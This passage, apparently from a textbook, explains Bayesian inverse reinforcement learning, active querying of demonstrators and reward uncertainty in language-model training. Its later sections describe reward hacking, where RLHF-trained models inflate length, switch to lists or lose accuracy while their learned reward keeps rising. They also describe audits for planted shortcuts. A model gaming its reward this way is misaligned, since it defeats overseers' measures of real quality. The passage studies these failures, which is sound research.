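At the courtyard gate, the robot's best guess is to take the shortcut. If it uses the 95% quantile, it asks first because of the possible loss of 10.5. It would go ahead without asking if it used the 90% quantile, which doesn't reflect that loss.

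On grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the policy's loss faster than random questions or an older method that selects questions based on uncertainty about the expert's policy. In one example, the older method chose another question about a type of square that the robot couldn't avoid from that side of the grid, so the answer couldn't change the route. ActiveVaR chose a question about a square that the robot could avoid.

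Brown and colleagues also had the robot show a trajectory to a person, who marked its good and bad parts. ActiveVaR learned less per question than a method based on information gain, but it chose each question in 0.01 seconds, while the other method took 866. In simulated table-setting tasks, it learned where to put a vase or a spoon with smaller errors than when questions were chosen at random. The company can also use the final quantile to justify stopping the questions, although this depends on the posterior being right.

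ActiveVaR can request a demonstration in the wrong place because it counts losses from later decisions. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two junctions in a row. At the first, one turn is worth 2 and the other $-2$, and at the second, one is worth 10 and the other $-10$, but the robot can't tell which turn is better at either junction. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it could lose 22 starting from the first junction and 20 starting from the second, so ActiveVaR requests a demonstration at the first. If runs start equally often at either junction, that demonstration lowers the expected loss only from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas one at the second would lower it to 1. A demonstration that continued through both junctions would avoid the problem.

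### A guarantee for the apprentice policy

Bajgar and colleagues' other criterion, PAC-EIG, aims for a policy that is "probably approximately correct". This means that, under the posterior, it loses no more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For each state and each alternative action, the criterion considers three possibilities:

- The alternative is no better than the apprentice's action.
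- It is better by less than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$.
- It is better by at least that much.

The robot asks for the demonstration it expects to be most informative about which of these holds. The factor $1-\gamma$ ensures that small losses at every step add up to no more than $\varepsilon$.

They prove that as long as no policy meets the standard, some question has at least a minimum expected information gain. The total uncertainty is finite, so the process must end. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the expected number of questions is at most

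$$\frac{4\log(3)\,|S|^2|A|^3(|A|-1)^4}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}.$$

This is the first such guarantee for active IRL with fallible experts, but the number is about 1.5 trillion with 100 states, four actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$. The guarantee also assumes that the prior, the Boltzmann model and the value of $\beta$ are correct.

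In practice, far fewer questions were enough. On random grids of 100 states with two possible starting points, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the standard with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ after 50 single-action questions, and its policies by then had no loss under the true reward. Reward-EIG, ActiveVaR and the unweighted version all did worse because they asked about states that hardly mattered. On grids of 64 states where runs could start anywhere, the new criteria and ActiveVaR performed about equally well.

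### Asking with an approximate posterior

These experiments used small grids, where a sampler can recompute the posterior after every answer. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested whether QVIRL could replace the sampler. On random grids, the learner used Reward-EIG to choose which demonstrations to request, up to 30 of five steps each. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. AVRIL's intervals are too narrow, so it has little basis for choosing a useful request.

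In the moon-landing task, QVIRL started with one demonstration and chose among 100 starting states for further ten-step segments. With either Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR, it did much better than random choice, which was the only baseline. All the candidate states came from expert data, so the experiment shows that QVIRL can choose well among situations the expert has visited. It doesn't test whether QVIRL would find something like the courtyard, where Ana has never been.

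### Demonstrations in several environments

All these criteria choose where in a fixed environment the expert should act, but her behaviour in that environment can't answer some questions about her reward. For example, as long as jams occur 30% of the time, Ana's trips can't distinguish the reward function in which she is indifferent to jams from the redistributed one in which she likes them. The expected information gain about which one is right is exactly 0, however many trips she makes.

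If roadworks raised the chance of a jam to 80%, Ana's choice of route would separate the two hypotheses, because the main road would then be better only if she likes jams. Assuming she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, she would be about 15,000 times as likely to take the canal path if she is indifferent to jams as if she likes them.

Amin and Singh proposed learning from several environments for this reason. The expert's behaviour in each environment is compatible with a different set of reward functions, and her true reward function must belong to every set. In the town with 100 junctions, one policy leaves 100 numbers undetermined. Adding a policy from a second environment can determine every reward up to a constant, if the environments differ in the way Cao and colleagues' result requires.

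The company can also change the environment in which Ana gives a demonstration. It could close the canal path for a morning or send her to a district with different streets, choosing the change with the highest expected information gain. Bajgar and colleagues mention that Buening and colleagues (2024) developed a method of this kind, in which the learner picks the transition probabilities for each demonstration from a set of options.

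Even so, no set of environments can rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation of Ana's behaviour, because it predicts the same choices as the original explanation in every town.

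## Reward distributions for language models

The courier company also runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions. The vendor claims to have trained the underlying language model to be helpful. The company wants to know what the training rewarded, but the only behaviour it can observe is the text the model produces.

The simplest way to apply inverse reinforcement learning to text is to treat the prompt $x$ as the state and the whole completion $y$ as a single action, after which the run ends. This removes transition probabilities and discounting, and reduces potential shaping to adding the same constant to the reward of every completion of a given prompt.

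The Boltzmann likelihood would need a denominator that sums over every text the model could have written. Pairs of completions avoid this sum. Human annotators, for example, often see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, they prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

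Under the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta = 1$, an answer with a reward of 2 beats an answer with a reward of 1 in 73% of comparisons.

Developers use such pairs in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model, a network that scores completions, and then train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

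where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training. The penalty keeps the new model's text close to what $\pi_0$ would write, and $\tau$ sets its strength. The best policy multiplies each completion's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) compare a language model before and after RLHF and infer a distribution over the rewards that could explain the change. So that they could check the result, they trained small open language models themselves, rewarding text that a toxicity classifier scored as harmless. On high-risk prompts, the share of toxic completions fell from 12–26% to 2% or less for most models.

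Each prompt then gave a pair, with the trained model's completion as the preferred one, $o^+$, and the original model's as the rejected one, $o^-$. The inference has five steps:

1. A frozen language model turns each completion into a list of numbers $\phi(o)$, the averages of its internal states. The reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(o) = \theta^\top \phi(o)$.
2. Each weight gets a normal prior with mean zero.
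3. The likelihood is the product of $\sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top(\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-))\big)$ over all pairs, with a fixed $\alpha$.
4. Variational inference fits a normal distribution with a separate mean and variance for each weight.
5. The pairs arrive in five rounds, and the posterior from each round serves as the prior for the next. After each round, the auditor records the log-determinant of the covariance, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the variances.

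A model of preferences applies here if RLHF reached its optimum, even though nobody compared the two texts in a pair. At that optimum, the trained model's probability for each text is its probability under the original model times $e^{R/\tau}$, up to a constant for each prompt. Given the two texts without labels, the odds that the trained model generated $y_1$ and the original generated $y_2$, rather than the reverse, are then $e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\tau}$. This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\alpha = 1/\tau$.

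Bou and colleagues repeated the audit with models trained on a helpfulness reward. The table gives results for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The single-text score is the probability that the inferred reward ranks a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

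| Measure | Detoxification, 1B | Detoxification, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Single-text score | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Single-text calibration error | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1285 | −778 | −1184 |

The inferred reward recognises toxicity well, especially with the larger model's features. It recognises helpfulness less well, and the larger model hardly helps.

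The calibration results for pairs are hard to interpret. Bou and colleagues report a Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, of 0.053 for the smaller detoxified model. Every wrongly ranked pair has a squared gap of at least 0.25, so with 24.8% of pairs wrong, the score can't be below 0.062. The reported score and error rate must describe different sets of predictions, perhaps before and after recalibration.

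### Splitting the uncertainty and planting shortcuts

The auditor also asks why a prediction is uncertain. For a yes-or-no label $y$, such as whether a text is toxic,

$$H[y \mid o, D] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid o, \theta]\big] + I(\theta; y \mid o, D).$$

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty, and the expectation is its aleatoric part. The mutual information $I$ is its epistemic part, the same expected information gain that the robot used to choose its questions for Ana. Suppose half the posterior puts the chance that a text is toxic at 90% and the other half puts it at 10%. The total uncertainty is then 1 bit, of which 0.53 bits are epistemic. If the whole posterior put the chance at 50%, the total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric.

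For single texts, total uncertainty stayed high over the five rounds, falling from about 0.64 to 0.57 out of a maximum of 0.69. The epistemic part was small, so Bou and colleagues attribute the rest to inherently ambiguous texts. But the split depends on the features. If they can't represent sarcasm, a sarcastic text looks ambiguous even when its meaning is clear to a reader. The 8B model's better scores suggest that some of the smaller model's apparent ambiguity came from limits in its features.

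To test for shortcuts, Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and checked which signal best identified the resulting completions. The variance of the inferred reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The mean reward scored 0.63 to 0.71, and the toxicity classifier's output scored close to chance.

The reward's variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Much of this follows from the algebra, because for standardised features the variance is $\sum_j v_j\,\phi_j(o)^2$, where $v_j$ is the variance of weight $j$. This sum is itself a squared distance from the average training text. The variance is therefore useful for detecting unfamiliar text, but it may miss a shortcut that was present throughout the training data, because that shortcut would look familiar.

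### Retraining with the inferred reward

Finally, Bou and colleagues trained the original model again, using the posterior's mean reward instead of the toxicity classifier. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which are harmless but useless. With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward.

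They conclude that the posterior must narrow before anyone trains on it. This experiment can't separate the effect of narrowing from the benefit of more data, because training used only the posterior mean, and later means were based on more pairs. The inferred reward also depends only on the completion, so it can't penalise an answer for ignoring the question. Only the penalty for departing from the original model discourages such answers.

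### What a narrow posterior shows

Bou and colleagues treat a falling log-determinant as direct evidence that ambiguity is shrinking, and say that a rise would indicate conflicting data or a misspecified reward. With this likelihood, though, the best-fitting normal distribution can never widen. The variance of each weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{v_j^{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{v_j^{\text{old}}} + \alpha^2 \sum_{\text{pairs}} \big(\phi_j(o^+) - \phi_j(o^-)\big)^2\; \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)],$$

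where $p$ is the predicted probability of the recorded label. Nothing in the sum is negative, so the variance falls or stays the same whatever the labels are. Contradictory labels can even make it fall faster, since they keep $p$ near 0.5, where $p(1-p)$ is largest. Take a single feature that differs by 1 in every pair, with $\alpha = 1$ and a prior variance of 1. After 100 pairs labelled by coin tosses, the variance is about 0.04. If 90 of the 100 labels agree, it is about 0.09.

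A narrow posterior therefore shows that the pairs leave little uncertainty about the weights of the chosen features. Tests on new pairs, such as the one that gave the 75% accuracy above, are needed to show whether those weights explain the behaviour.

The log-determinant exaggerates how much the auditor has learned because it adds up over all the weights. In a comparison on the 1B model, it was −196 after one round and −897 after five. If there is one feature for each of the model's 2,048 internal units, the typical standard deviation of a weight fell only from 0.95 to 0.80. The 8B model has twice as many units, so its log-determinant of −1285 corresponds to a typical standard deviation of 0.85, which is larger than the 1B model's 0.80. Processing the data in rounds adds no information, since exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior from five small batches as from one large one.

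Even an accurate and narrow posterior can miss the true objective. Suppose the vendor rewarded the chatbot for admitting delays, while the auditor's features record only politeness and length. If admissions are usually polite, the posterior will concentrate on rewards that favour politeness, and more pairs will narrow it further. It will then make wrong predictions about a polite answer that hides a delay.

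A good fit also doesn't show that the model pursues anything. For any two language models, the reward $\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$ explains the pairs perfectly. If the vendor had made rude words less likely without using a reward or any training, the same method would still infer an aversion to rudeness. That inferred reward would restate the model's behaviour as a preference, just as a reward function can restate Ana's habits as preferences. Bou and colleagues knew that a reward had produced the change in their experiments because they had chosen the reward themselves.

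### A reward for every token

Other work puts distributions into the reward models that developers use to train language models. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* treats text as a series of decisions, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Its method, AVA, builds on AVRIL and adds two outputs to a language model: a Q-value for every possible next token, and the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over the current token's reward.

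AVA can learn from good examples alone, using AVRIL's objective, or from pairs of chosen and rejected texts. With pairs, it makes the chosen text's tokens more likely and the rejected text's tokens less likely, while keeping rewards consistent with the Q-values. Another term in the objective raises the chosen text's final reward above the rejected text's.

The table shows how often reward models built on the small BART model gave the chosen text a higher reward.

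| Training method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 69.0% | 67.6% | 59.3% |
| AVA, pairs | 72.3% | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| AVA, pairs, without the prior or the link to Q-values | 67.5% | 65.4% | 58.5% |
| AVA, chosen texts only | 70.4% | 69.2% | 59.0% |

Linking rewards to Q-values, along with the prior, clearly improves accuracy here, but the improvement mostly disappeared in the language models trained on these rewards. The reward models used to train them were based on GPT-2, on which AVA's lead in accuracy was smaller. Compared with a model trained on Bradley–Terry rewards, AVA's model won 9.2% of comparisons on harmlessness, lost 9.1% and tied the rest. On summaries, it won 18.5% and lost 15.2%.

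The paper presents these results as a sign of less reward hacking, meaning less exploitation of errors in the reward model, but it doesn't track true quality as training continues. The training used only the mean of each reward distribution, so the standard deviations had no direct effect on the language model. Their size also depends heavily on a weight the user chooses, a weakness carried over from AVRIL.

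### Which uncertainty estimate is best?

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to attach an uncertainty estimate to a reward model:

- Twenty small networks read the internal states of one frozen language model, and the spread of their scores is the uncertainty.
- Eight copies of the language model differ in small sets of trainable weights, called LoRA adapters.
- One fine-tuned model produces 20 scores, each with a different random part of its last layer switched off.
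- A linear reward on frozen features gets a normal posterior, much as in the Alignment Auditor, but with correlations between the weights.

Each method gives a completion a score plus or minus a margin. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two completions don't overlap. The comparison's ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and learned from three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs.

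The linear posterior did best in most settings, but the small networks beat it on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting language model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that use frozen features did much better with a model already trained on 26 million preference pairs than with a general-purpose one, which most earlier studies had used.

In the main calibration test, predicted probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average, and observed frequencies fell outside the predicted bounds by less than 0.01. The second result is weak evidence on its own, because very wide bounds would also produce it.

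*RewardUQ* also explains which kind of uncertainty these methods measure. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the reward is fixed and all the randomness lies in the annotator's choice, so the uncertainty about the reward is purely epistemic. Some studies instead add random noise to the reward itself. Pairwise comparisons do little to distinguish a noisy reward from a fixed one. Annotators prefer the better text about 77% of the time if the reward gap has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, or if it is fixed at 1.24.

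### Scoring unfinished solutions

A process reward model scores a partly finished solution by the probability that the language model will go on to reach the correct answer. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of such a score into two parts. If $\pi_1$ generated the training data, $\pi_2$ is the model in use and $q^{\pi}$ is the true chance of success under model $\pi$, then

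$$r - q^{\pi_2} = (r - q^{\pi_1}) + (q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2}).$$

The scorer may be inaccurate even for the model it learned from, and its scores will be too optimistic if the model in use is weaker than that one.

Their method, BayesianPRM, addresses both errors with an ensemble of scorers. A separate network learns a weight for each scorer on a given solution, based on how well the scorer would have predicted the number of successes in held-out attempts. BayesianPRM then multiplies each weight by $e^{-r/\beta_2}$, where $r$ is the scorer's score, to favour low scores, and returns the weighted average. If two scorers with equal learned weights give 0.9 and 0.5 and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, the result is 0.62 instead of 0.70.

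On four benchmarks of reasoning about images, BayesianPRM reduced the average calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186. Qiao and colleagues also had a model write 16 answers to each question and kept the one BayesianPRM scored highest. The chosen answer was correct 56.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% for a standard scorer and 51.8% for a single answer. Removing either of the two adjustments lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points on each benchmark.

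The "reward" here is a prediction about a language model's success, not a measure of what anyone wants. The shift towards low scores corrects a known bias more than it expresses uncertainty. If the model in use were stronger than the one that produced the training data, the same shift would make the scores less accurate.

### Does penalising uncertainty prevent over-optimisation?

Over-optimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising during training while the true quality of the text falls. Gao and colleagues documented this in 2023, using a stronger reward model to stand in for true quality.

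Small errors in the reward can have large effects because the best policy weights each completion by $e^{r/\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.5$, overrating a completion by 2 points multiplies its probability relative to the others by about 55. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss from an imperfect reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\tau$.

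Averaging several reward models helps if their errors differ. If only one of five overrates the completion by 2 points, the average overrates it by 0.4, and the factor falls from 55 to 2.2. If all five make the same mistake, the factor is still 55. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a large ensemble approaches the performance of the true reward when errors are unbiased, but that averaging does not remove errors the models share.

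An ensemble can also go further and penalise disagreement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives several common penalties from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

The formula gives the mean score when $\tau$ is very large and the lowest score when $\tau$ is very small. For normally distributed rewards, it equals the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\tau)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. Suppose four reward models score an answer 3 and a fifth scores it −2. With $\tau = 0.5$, the exact formula gives −1.2, while the version for normal rewards gives −3, which is lower than any of the five scores. The paper, which reports no experiments, still recommends the normal version for small ensembles, where the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate.

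Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the most informative experiments, in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but they disagreed much more about language model outputs that had been optimized to score highly on one of them.

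Ensembles of five reward models improved results, especially if the members came from different pretraining runs. In one summarisation test, a single reward model or an ensemble chose the best of several candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared that choice with the output of the model before RLHF. The single reward model's choice won 85.3% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. During RLHF, the scores the larger model gave to outputs sometimes fell as training continued. This happened most with single reward models and least with separately pretrained ensembles.

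Most of the benefit came from averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, which penalises disagreement directly. This did slightly better than the plain mean for smaller models on one task, but the differences were small overall and the mean was usually the best or close to it. An earlier study by Coste and colleagues was more favourable to penalties, but it used synthetic preference labels.

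None of the reward-model ensembles tested eliminated reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length. All the models in the ensemble gave these habits higher rewards, so penalising disagreement between the models did not discourage them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern with school mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known. Using several evaluators made training smoother, but eventually accuracy fell while their combined reward kept rising.

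Penalising uncertain rewards can therefore delay over-optimisation, but there is only weak evidence that it works better than simple averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest using uncertainty estimates that grow with distance from the training data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty of this kind, which lowers the reward when a text's features are unusual compared with those of text the model produced before RLHF. This penalty may catch errors that all ensemble members share, but it will also penalise good answers that are unusual.

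### When annotators disagree

The spread in a reward model's predictions can also come from differences in what people want. In 2024, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of one number. The distribution accounts for information missing from the data, such as who made each comparison.

Suppose half the annotators value a joking answer at 3 and half at −3, while everyone values a plain answer at 0 and a detailed one at 1. The joking and plain answers each win half the comparisons between them, so a single reward function would have to rate them equally. They would then beat the detailed answer equally often, but the joking answer does so 45% of the time and the plain one 27%. Even anonymous comparisons can therefore reveal disagreement, provided the Bradley–Terry model holds for each annotator.

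Variational preference learning (Poddar et al., 2024) infers a code for each person from a few of their comparisons, as the latent-variable methods do for demonstrators, and gives this code to the reward model as an extra input. The chatbot can then joke with the customers who like it. If the chatbot can't identify the customer, it has to use one style for everybody, and the company faces the same choice as with the van that carries both Ben and Carla. A penalty on the spread of rewards would favour the plain answer over the joke.
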